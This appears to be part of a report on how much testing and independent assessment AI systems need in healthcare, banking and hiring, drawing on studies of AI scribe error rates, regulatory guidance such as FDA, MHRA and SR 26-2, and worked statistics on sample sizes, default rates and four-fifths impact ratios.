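Level I systems need no peer review. The department must consult at least one qualified expert at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV. At all three levels, it must publish the review or a plain summary. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The expert can be an academic, a researcher at a non-profit, a contractor or an official from another government body, so the reviewer isn't always very independent of the department. Publication partly compensates for this because other people can see what the reviewer looked at.

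On the Canadian scale, sorting meter readings would be level I and need no reviewer, but missing a gas leak could cause permanent harm. The Canadian directive would not cover a private supplier's inbox.

Colorado, by contrast, has dropped its plan to make companies that use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a home, carry out regular impact assessments. The state's 2024 AI Act included this requirement, but a later law, SB 26-189, replaced the Act and left it out. Companies could have done the assessments themselves, so the Act would not have guaranteed an independent check, but it would have created a written record that an independent checker could start from.

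### What an outside assessment is worth at present

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, suggests that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise and perspectives than internal reviewers. It also warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

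That difficulty is greater for a general chatbot than for an inbox with eight queues, where an assessor can count misfiled emails without settling deep questions about measurement. Finding a good assessor and paying for one are bigger obstacles for the supplier.

The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the country's AI assurance market at 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear. No UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing AI assurance certifications. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, similarly describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

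Skilled assessors are also scarce. They may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the client's industry, and the roadmap reports that smaller firms struggle to recruit and keep such people. For the gas messages, the supplier would probably do better to pair a tester with an experienced gas engineer than to look for one person who is both.

Assessors also complain that clients don't give them enough information. Some clients worry about commercial secrets, and others never recorded the information. An outside assessor who sees only a slide with the figure "99.6% accurate" can't regrade the outputs. The supplier can avoid this by keeping the raw emails, outputs and grades and agreeing on access before work starts.

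The time an independent check takes can matter more than its fee. The roadmap reports that certification under the Common Criteria, a security scheme for IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost. The supplier's own evidence lasts three months, so a certificate that took six months would probably describe a workflow that had since changed.

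Who pays the assessor also matters, because a firm that depends on its clients for repeat work has a reason to be gentle with them. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed that this tension was worrying, but added that Redwood depends little on official relationships with AI developers, so being shut out would not threaten its existence. Most commercial assessors don't have that security. It helps if the operations manager, not the project team, picks the assessor and receives the full report, and if the fee is the same whatever the result.

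Even an honest and skilled assessor can check the wrong thing. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Their example is New York City's audit rule for hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. An audit of the supplier's overall sorting accuracy would have the same flaw, because it could be correct and still barely cover the gas messages.

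The UK government considered three remedies: certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market and its standards too immature for the other two. A group of professional and standards bodies is to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, and to work towards a professional certificate or register. This should make it easier to find a competent person, but it won't show whether that person drew a random sample.

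For now, the supplier should judge an outside report by the work behind it, because the assessor's name is weak evidence. Before hiring an assessor, the supplier can ask whether they will choose the test cases themselves, how many they will grade, and whether the report will include the raw counts. An assessor who only interviews the team and reviews its documents may still find gaps in responsibility, but a colleague who grades a fresh random sample would give the supplier better evidence about the failure rate.

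## Health applications

A clinic might use a language model to remind patients of appointments, draft notes of their visits, suggest how urgently to see them (triage) or propose a diagnosis. These uses are listed from least to most consequential, and each stops being low-risk at a different point.

| Use | Ordinary failure | Where it stops being low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Patient comes on the wrong day and rebooks | The message also tells the patient how to prepare, or the clinic discharges anyone who misses a visit |
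| Drafted visit note | Irrelevant sentence, which the doctor deletes | Somebody treats the patient on the strength of an unchecked note |
| Triage suggestion | Patient with a minor complaint waits too long | Any patient on the list could get worse while waiting |
| Diagnosis | Wrong suggestion, which a test rules out | From the start, because a missed illness goes untreated |

Appointment reminders need little testing, because a program can check every date against the booking system before the message goes out. They need more once the model writes its own instructions to patients, because a patient mistakenly told to stop taking a blood thinner has no reason to suspect an error.

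AI-drafted notes are the easiest application to misjudge, because writing up what a doctor has already decided looks clerical. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. A pharmacist or another doctor may later act on that note without having heard the conversation. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, list errors that doctors found in drafts at a Californian health system. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Others gave a wrong dose or incorrectly recorded that the patient had diabetes. In a simulation described in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded "no known allergies" for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

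All of these read like good notes, and only someone who was in the room or has the recording can tell that they are wrong.

### How often AI-written notes are wrong

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of 25 mock consultations. The team tried 18 versions of its workflow, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

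Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, meaning that nothing in the conversation supported them. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, because they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

These figures are averages over 18 versions of very different quality, so they don't describe any one product. The version that had the model list the facts before writing the note made 25 major hallucinations, compared with four for a simpler prompt. One of the best versions made two, with no major omissions in 25 notes. That result still leaves an upper bound of 11% on the share of notes with a major omission, and the team had been adjusting its prompts against the same 25 consultations. Most of the authors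 worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe.

Taylor and colleagues studied a commercial scribe with real patients. Over two months in 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. If the rest were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious.

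The doctors rated notes of their own visits, usually within hours, and may have missed things they had forgotten. Most also rated fewer notes than the study asked for. They were supposed to correct every draft, but where the vendor supplied editing figures, 15% of notes had no edits, though some of those may not have needed any.

The most recent of the three studies, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found the highest rate. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of notes, at least one error withstood the panel's review. The figure was 24.8% when excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented. Two of the products described physical examinations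 in notes of telephone calls. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12.

A measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a failure, depending on the standard. A hospital can't compare two suppliers' error rates unless both used the same pass rule.

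*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper, reports that AI graders do little better than chance at noticing omissions, which made up 54 to 86% of errors in three human audits. According to the paper, the strict method behind the 31.3% probably undercounts omissions too. A hospital therefore needs people to compare at least some notes with the recording.

### What 50 clean notes would show

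Part of the gap between 1.47% and 31.3% comes from counting different things.

| Study | Who checked | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 50 doctors, using transcripts | Note sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The treating doctors | Notes with an error rated 4 or 5 for harm | 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models, with doctors checking a sample | Notes with any confirmed failure | 31.3% |

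The notes in the Asgari study averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the rate per note would still be many times the rate per sentence. The rate per note is more useful to a hospital because one wrong sentence can harm a patient.

Suppose a hospital checks 50 random notes and finds no serious errors. The upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 5.8% of notes, so a hospital that writes 1,000 notes a week could still have 58 with a serious error. A supplier could count the same 50 notes as about 1,440 sentences without a serious error and report an upper bound of 0.2% of sentences, which sounds far safer but is based on the same evidence.

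Fifty clean notes would not rule out the 5.3% rate that Taylor and colleagues found. The 299 clean notes needed to rule out 1% should come from many doctors and kinds of visit.

### Testing a model that predicts risk

Triage and diagnostic tools often give a probability, such as a 30% chance that a patient will need intensive care. If that patient doesn't need it, the tool wasn't necessarily wrong, so testers can't just count passes and failures. They check whether patients who needed intensive care had higher predicted risks than those who didn't (discrimination), and whether about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk needed it (calibration). Testing an existing model like this on new data is called external validation.

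The number of patients who have the outcome matters more than the total. Suppose testers want to know whether a model predicts the right number of deaths overall. The standard error of the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, if the model is right on average, is roughly:

standard error ≈ √((1 − share who die) ÷ number of deaths)

If 43% of 1,000 patients die, there are 430 deaths, and the standard error is about 4% of the death rate. If 2% die, there are only 20 deaths, and the standard error is 22% of the death rate. The other 980 patients add very little to the test of a model, because almost any model will correctly give most of them a low risk.

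*P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of surgery for ovarian cancer, estimates how many patients would be needed to validate a new model for three outcomes, assuming the model has moderate discrimination.

| Outcome | Share of patients | Patients needed | Expected number with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 50% | 416 | 208 |
| Serious complication | 20% | 1,538 | 308 |
| Death | 2% | 18,839 | 377 |

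The total grows 45-fold from the first row to the last, while the number of patients with the outcome doesn't even double.

For years, researchers used a simpler rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended these numbers in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, after testing six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. The rule was a sensible starting point, but the number needed also depends on the model and how widely its predictions vary. For example, if nearly every patient gets a predicted risk between 10 and 15%, it is hard to tell whether patients with higher predictions are at higher risk.

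In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) replace the rule with a calculation. The tester states how common the outcome is, how well the model should perform, how its predictions are spread and how precise each result must be. Free software then calculates a sample size for each measure of performance, and the tester uses the largest.

One example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with Covid-19 will deteriorate. About 43% of these patients did. Measuring discrimination, or how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't, takes 347 patients. Measuring the calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme, takes 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The 100-patient rule would have allowed a study of 233, of whom about 100 would deteriorate. Across simulated studies of that size, the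 observed risk for patients with the same predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. With 949 patients, it varied by 5 to 15 points.

The calculation still involves judgement. Estimating the calibration slope about a third more precisely raises the total from 949 to 2,137, and Riley and colleagues doubt that the small gain would justify the cost. The tester also has to guess before the test how well the model will perform, although a pilot study can help.

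The method also works for AI models, because validation tests only the predictions, not how the model produces them. But *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, which extends the method, assumes that the same patient details always give the same predicted risk. A language model may give 20% on one run and 35% on the next, so the tester has to fix its settings or define the prediction as an average of several runs. Visit notes contain no prediction to calibrate, so the tester can use the ordinary counts of good and bad notes.

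### Where US device rules begin

A tool's regulatory status determines whether anyone outside the hospital and the supplier has to check it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when the agency considers software that advises health professionals a medical device. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how FDA interprets the law.

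Such software falls outside the device rules only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

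Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options generally fails the third condition. But under the January revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions. The agency illustrates the limits with pairs of similar tools.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees it as a device |
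|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury |

The FDA oversees much emergency triage software because a doctor in a hurry can't review the software's reasoning and is more likely to accept its answer. It also oversees software that advises patients directly, although other FDA policies exempt some low-risk products. Software that summarizes patient information for a doctor can fall outside the device rules.

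FDA's draft scheme for drug makers rates how serious a wrong decision would be, but these four conditions mostly concern the kind of data and how the doctor uses the advice. A tool that meets all four can still contribute to a serious mistake, and FDA doesn't review it before sale, so the hospital's own testing may be the only check.

### Europe and the UK

European and British device rules put products in classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers can declare most class I software compliant themselves. For class IIa and above, an outside organisation has to certify the product. This is called a notified body in the EU and an approved body in Great Britain. The EU's rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, and the AI Act will add requirements from August 2028. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality system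 and evidence, but it doesn't test the product on each hospital's patients.

In July 2026, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, clarified when a scribe counts as a medical device. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe isn't a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. It becomes one if it also suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. An ordinary scribe also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", and a disclaimer elsewhere doesn't change that. Software that estimates the probability of a disease is likely to be class IIa if doctors are meant to rely on it when choosing treatment.

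The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that two similar tools could face different rules because of how their makers describe them. It also argues that even a summary involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. The errors described above support this second point.

Suppliers previously needed class I registration to join the NHS list of scribes, and the college regrets the removal of that requirement. Keeping it would have left manufacturers subject to device rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. But it would not have guaranteed an independent test, because class I doesn't require certification by an outside body.

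Most of the checking therefore falls to the hospital. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks organisations in England to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer and complete DCB0160, the safety standard for organisations that use health software, including a log of hazards
- confirm that the supplier has completed DCB0129, the matching standard for manufacturers
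- assess the data protection risks
- have users approve every output before anyone acts on it
- keep auditing notes, using data that the hospital collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer
- confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents

Pilots must meet the same requirements and can last no more than four months. In their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and MHRA also tell boards to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including AI model updates.

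None of these steps requires testing by someone independent of both the hospital and the supplier. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England staff check only that submissions are complete. The safety investigator HSSIB is investigating scribes in hospitals and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. HSSIB warns in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks.

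### Each hospital, or a shared laboratory?

A good result in one place may not hold in another. Fox and colleagues found failures in 43.4% of notes from British primary care consultations and 28.3% of notes from American ones, although both sets used the same three products. But the consultations also differed in other ways, and each one produced four notes. If notes from the same consultation tend to share errors, the 408 notes could carry little more information than 102 independent notes, and chance could explain the difference.

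The Covid-19 model performed better. Its developers built it with data from 66,705 patients in England, Scotland and Wales, and it remained well calibrated for a separate group of 8,239 patients in London. Riley and colleagues still want a new validation because vaccines and other treatments have since changed who deteriorates. Tools that summarise medical text have had much less external testing. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies in which only two used data from institutions or populations outside the model's development.

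Rare outcomes are the strongest reason to share the work. A hospital that performs 3,000 operations a year would take more than six years to collect the 18,839 patients needed to validate the death predictions in the surgery example. Twenty such hospitals together could collect them in under four months. A shared laboratory could also test every AI scribe on the same recorded consultations and apply one pass rule, so that hospitals could compare the results.

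It would also help with skills. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that many hospital trusts lacked the resources or expertise to assess electronic prescribing systems properly, and testing a language model is unlikely to be easier.

A laboratory can't tell a hospital how well an AI scribe will work with its patients' accents, noisy clinics or record system. A good average across 20 hospitals could hide one where the tool works badly. The laboratory also can't measure how carefully the hospital's doctors check the scribe's drafts. *From authoring to editing* notes that published studies of scribes mostly measure time saved and workload, and don't show whether doctors catch the errors.

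Local testing can be simple. In the Californian pilot, doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form, not counting the time spent reading the note. If a hospital rated 300 random notes and found serious errors in 16, the 95% range for its true rate would be 3.3 to 8.5%. That is precise enough to detect whether a scribe does far worse there than elsewhere, but not whether it does slightly worse.

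For AI scribes, it would make sense for a shared laboratory to compare products and look for rare, serious errors, while each hospital checks a few hundred of its own notes and plants errors to test whether its reviewers catch them. For triage and diagnosis, hospitals should pool their data for the main validation but report results for each site. A hospital with too few cases to judge its own result should say so rather than assume the pooled average applies to it.

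## Financial applications

A bank might use a language model as an assistant that summarises policies for staff, and another model to score loan applicants. If the assistant gets the travel expense limit wrong, someone has to resubmit a claim, but a wrong loan score can stop a person who would have repaid from buying a car, or lead the bank to lend to someone who can't afford the payments. The EU's AI Act classes the scoring of individual borrowers as high-risk, and Colorado's original AI Act also covered lending. No such law specifically names policy assistants, but they can also influence lending decisions.

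### How a policy assistant becomes part of a lending decision

At first, staff use the assistant to look things up. Each answer links to the relevant paragraph of the policy, so anyone with doubts can check it in half a minute.

The stakes are higher when a call-centre worker reads the assistant's answers to customers. If a customer asks whether pausing a payment will show on their credit record and the assistant wrongly answers no, the customer may not find out until another lender refuses them a mortgage a year later. If the bank then puts the assistant on its website, no employee sees the answers before customers do, and one outdated paragraph can mislead everyone who asks about that subject.

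The assistant can also affect people who never use it. Suppose a loan officer asks it whether income from a fixed-term contract counts towards a loan. The assistant relies on last year's policy and answers no, so the officer turns the applicant down. Every other applicant on a fixed-term contract could be rejected for the same reason, even though the assistant doesn't handle applications.

If only 1% of staff questions concern lending rules, a random sample will contain too few to show how well the assistant answers them. The bank needs a separate set of lending questions, as the energy supplier did for power cuts. Alternatively, it can have the assistant reply to lending questions with only a link to the lending manual, but then it has to test whether the assistant recognises such questions.

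US regulators make a similar distinction. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July 2026 that using AI directly in credit decisions about individual customers raises more serious legal difficulties than other uses, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). She wants lighter supervision for lower-risk uses.

### Materiality under SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The three are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates.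 A loan score fits that definition, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't.

How thoroughly a bank should test a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the value of the loans involved. Purpose is what the model is used for, and models that help a bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others. A high rating on either part alone can warrant more rigorous oversight.

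If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than record that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A model that forecasts how many people will phone the call centre might be immaterial, but it would become material if the bank started using its forecasts to decide how much cash to hold.

Risk increases with materiality, but also with complexity, poor data, doubtful assumptions and misuse. For example, a score that works well for car loans can be unreliable when a lender uses it for mortgages.

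An organisation outside banking that borrows this scheme should add a rating for harm to customers, because SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences and measures exposure from the bank's side. A thousand loans of $500 total $500,000, or 0.0017% of the assets of a $30 billion bank. The model that approves them barely matters by exposure alone, but a wrong refusal could leave someone unable to repair the car they drive to work.

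The guidance is also less strict than its predecessor. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

### Who should challenge a model

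SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge, and says the experts who provide it should be independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. Validation, the formal check of whether a model performs as expected, generally comes before the model's first use. If a bank needs a model too urgently to validate it first, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

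The Federal Reserve also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, already allowed some flexibility about structure. It said that validators should generally be people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the result, but it let developers do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed their work critically. It also said that independence was not an end in itself, and that supervisors should judge it by what validators did as well as by whom they reported to.

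The change is therefore mostly one of emphasis. The older guidance started from separating developers and validators and allowed exceptions, while SR 26-2 lets each bank decide how much independence is sufficient. It still lists conflicting incentives between the two groups as something to manage. The new approach suits a small bank where only two people understand the model. However, it is harder for an outsider to check, because judging whether a review was rigorous requires reading it, while checking a reporting line takes minutes.

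SR 11-7 also called for a review of each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no interval and lets the timing depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has.

### What footnote 3 leaves out

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The stated reason is that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance does cover conventional machine learning. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should still guide its choice of controls for anything excluded.

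SR 26-2 therefore covers a conventional loan score but not the policy assistant. If the bank replaces its score with a language model that reads applications and recommends decisions, the guidance no longer applies, even though applicants face the same risk. Many systems will combine the two kinds of model. If a language model reads payslips and passes the applicant's income to a conventional score, the guidance covers the score, and a validator should consider the quality of its inputs, which is a good reason to test the payslip reader as well.

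In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the three regulators would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), and the regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December.

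The OCC has since acted alone, announcing a framework for its examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework covers the kinds of AI that banks already use, and applies mostly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its name follows an executive order that relabelled AI. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, with more independent validation for the most consequential uses. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

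For the policy assistant, the most useful suggestion may be to write down what the system is not for, before launch and after any material change. A bank could rule out questions about who qualifies for a loan. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance, and that the framework doesn't create enforceable requirements.

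It also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own AI questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

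### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority stays closer to the 2011 US approach. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) expects a validation function that is independent of the people who develop and own the models. The principles apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, and they do not exclude generative AI.

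Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It applies to insurers as well as banks and is due to take effect on 1 May 2027. The regulator expects models to be assessed independently, and more intensively if they have a higher risk rating.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore described in a December 2024 paper how banks there check AI. The banks required independent validation or review before launching higher-risk systems, and most had colleagues review lower-risk ones. Review by colleagues would suit a policy assistant that only staff use. In November 2025, the authority proposed guidelines, covering generative AI and agents, that would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it.

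Neither these documents nor SR 26-2 gives a minimum number of test cases. A bank could therefore appoint an independent validator, follow the expected process and still test too few cases to support its claim.

### Twenty defaults in 1,000 loans

Validators of a loan score compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, a comparison SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis. This is difficult because defaults are rare and take months to appear.

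Suppose a bank uses a new score to make 1,000 two-year loans, and 20 of the borrowers (2%) will default. Predicting that everyone will repay would be 98% accurate, so a high accuracy figure is almost no evidence that the score works.

Early default data are even less informative. Banks commonly count a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days late. If the first payment is due after a month, no loan can reach that point until about the end of the fourth month. The table assumes that 10% of the eventual defaults appear within six months and 40% within a year.

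| Age of the loans | Defaults so far | Accuracy of predicting that everyone repays | 95% range for the eventual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 100% | No estimate possible |
| 6 months | 2 | 99.8% | 0.2% to 7.2% |
| 12 months | 8 | 99.2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| 24 months | 20 | 98.0% | 1.2% to 3.1% |

The accuracy figure looks best when it is based on the least evidence. The six- and 12-month ranges are also too narrow because they are calculated as if the timing of defaults were known, and a recession could change it.

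It takes even longer to learn whether the score separates good borrowers from bad ones. Suppose that after a year, five of the eight defaulters were among the 20% of borrowers with the riskiest scores. That is 63% of defaulters, compared with the 20% expected from a random score, but the 95% range runs from 24% to 91%. If it is 12 of 20 defaulters after two years, the range is still 36% to 81%.

The older medical rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200, gives a rough idea of what the bank needs. At a 2% default rate, that means following 5,000 to 10,000 loans for two years. To see 100 defaults after only one year, the bank would need 12,500 loans.

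The bank can get an answer sooner by running the new score on old loans, using only what it knew about each applicant at the time. If it made 20,000 similar loans three years ago, it already has about 400 defaults to test against. The weakness is that those borrowers faced different prices and interest rates, and the bank approved them under an older rule.

Old loans also lack some data that waiting won't provide, because the bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. If it turned down 600 applicants, it can't tell how many would have repaid, so the score could reject good borrowers for years without those errors appearing in the results. Like hiring tools, the score could also turn down some groups more often than others.

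The bank could lend to a random 100 of the applicants who fell just below the cutoff and can afford the payments, to estimate how often such applicants default. If each loan is for $5,000, ten borrowers default, and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the experiment would cost $30,000, ignoring interest. The 95% confidence interval for the group's default rate would be 4.9% to 17.6%, which is enough to show that these applicants are riskier than the approved ones.

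Missed payments give an earlier warning than defaults because they are more common. Suppose 4% of earlier borrowers missed a payment in their first three months, and 60 of the 1,000 new borrowers do. That many would miss one by chance well under 1% of the time, so the bank should investigate. But many people who miss a payment catch up, and a fault in the direct debit system could cause the same rise.

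Until enough defaults have appeared, the bank can limit how much it lends on the new score. With a cap of 1,000 loans of $5,000 and the same 60% loss on each default, a 2% default rate would cost it $60,000. A 7.2% rate, the highest compatible with the six-month results, would cost it $216,000. An independent validator should check whether the bank can bear that loss, how many defaults any accuracy figure is based on, and how old the loans were.

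## Employment applications

An employer might use a language model to arrange interviews and draft job adverts, and another program to rank applicants' CVs. Mistakes in scheduling and drafting usually do little damage, because an email can fix a double-booked interview and a manager can read a draft advert before it goes out. But a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job without anybody noticing.

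Clerical tools can end up selecting candidates, though. If a scheduler offers only weekday mornings and marks anyone who doesn't reply within a day as withdrawn, it screens out people who work shifts. An advert tool has a similar effect if it also chooses who sees the advert. The EU's AI Act counts targeting job adverts and filtering applications as high-risk, although it lets providers assess their own systems.

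### When sorting decides who gets seen

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 CVs. The employer may call the software advisory because the recruiter chooses whom to interview, but the ranking alone eliminates the other 360 applicants. If the software wrongly ranks a strong candidate 200th, nobody will read that CV and find the mistake.

The employer can look for such mistakes by having someone read a random 60 of the 360, mixed with high-ranked CVs so that the reader can't tell which are which. Even if none of the 60 deserves an interview, as many as 16 of the 360 still could. This check shows whether the ranking loses good candidates, but not whether it loses more of them from one group than another.

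### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

To compare groups, an auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go through to the next stage. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Such evidence matters in claims of disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

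Suppose a tool selects 45 of 150 applicants from group A (30%) and 12 of 50 from group B (24%). The impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had selected one fewer person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.73, and with one more it would have been 0.87.

The usual 95% range for a ratio starts from the standard error of its logarithm:

√(1/45 − 1/150 + 1/12 − 1/50) = 0.28

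Going 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back gives a range of 0.46 to 1.39. The tool might select people from group B at less than half the rate of group A, or at a considerably higher rate, so the audit can't show which group the tool favors, if either.

A pass mark of 0.80 would therefore often give the wrong answer at this sample size. A tool that truly selects 30% of both groups would fail about 37% of the time, because one group's measured selection rate would be less than 0.80 times the other's. A tool that truly selects 30% of group A and 18% of group B would pass about 17% of the time.

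### What more applicants can settle

If the selection rates stay at 30% and 24%, the range narrows as the numbers grow.

| Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | 95% range for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 0.46 to 1.39 |
| 600 | 200 | 0.61 to 1.05 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 0.76 to 0.85 |

With 2,000 applicants, the employer can conclude that the tool selects the two groups at different rates. But the true ratio is so close to 0.80 that even 20,000 applicants aren't enough to tell which side it is on. A ratio further from 0.80 takes fewer applicants to judge. If the rates were 30% and 27%, a ratio of 0.90, about 3,900 applicants would be enough to put the whole range above 0.80.

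An employer with 200 applicants a year would need ten years to collect 2,000, and by then it would have changed the software and the jobs. Pooling data from several years or employers provides a larger sample sooner, but can distort the result if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of those for office jobs, whatever their group. If 100 of group A's 150 applicants want warehouse work and only 10 of group B's 50 do, the pooled selection rates are 37% and 18%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.49, although the ratio for each type of job is 1.00. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job before combining them.

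### What altered names can show

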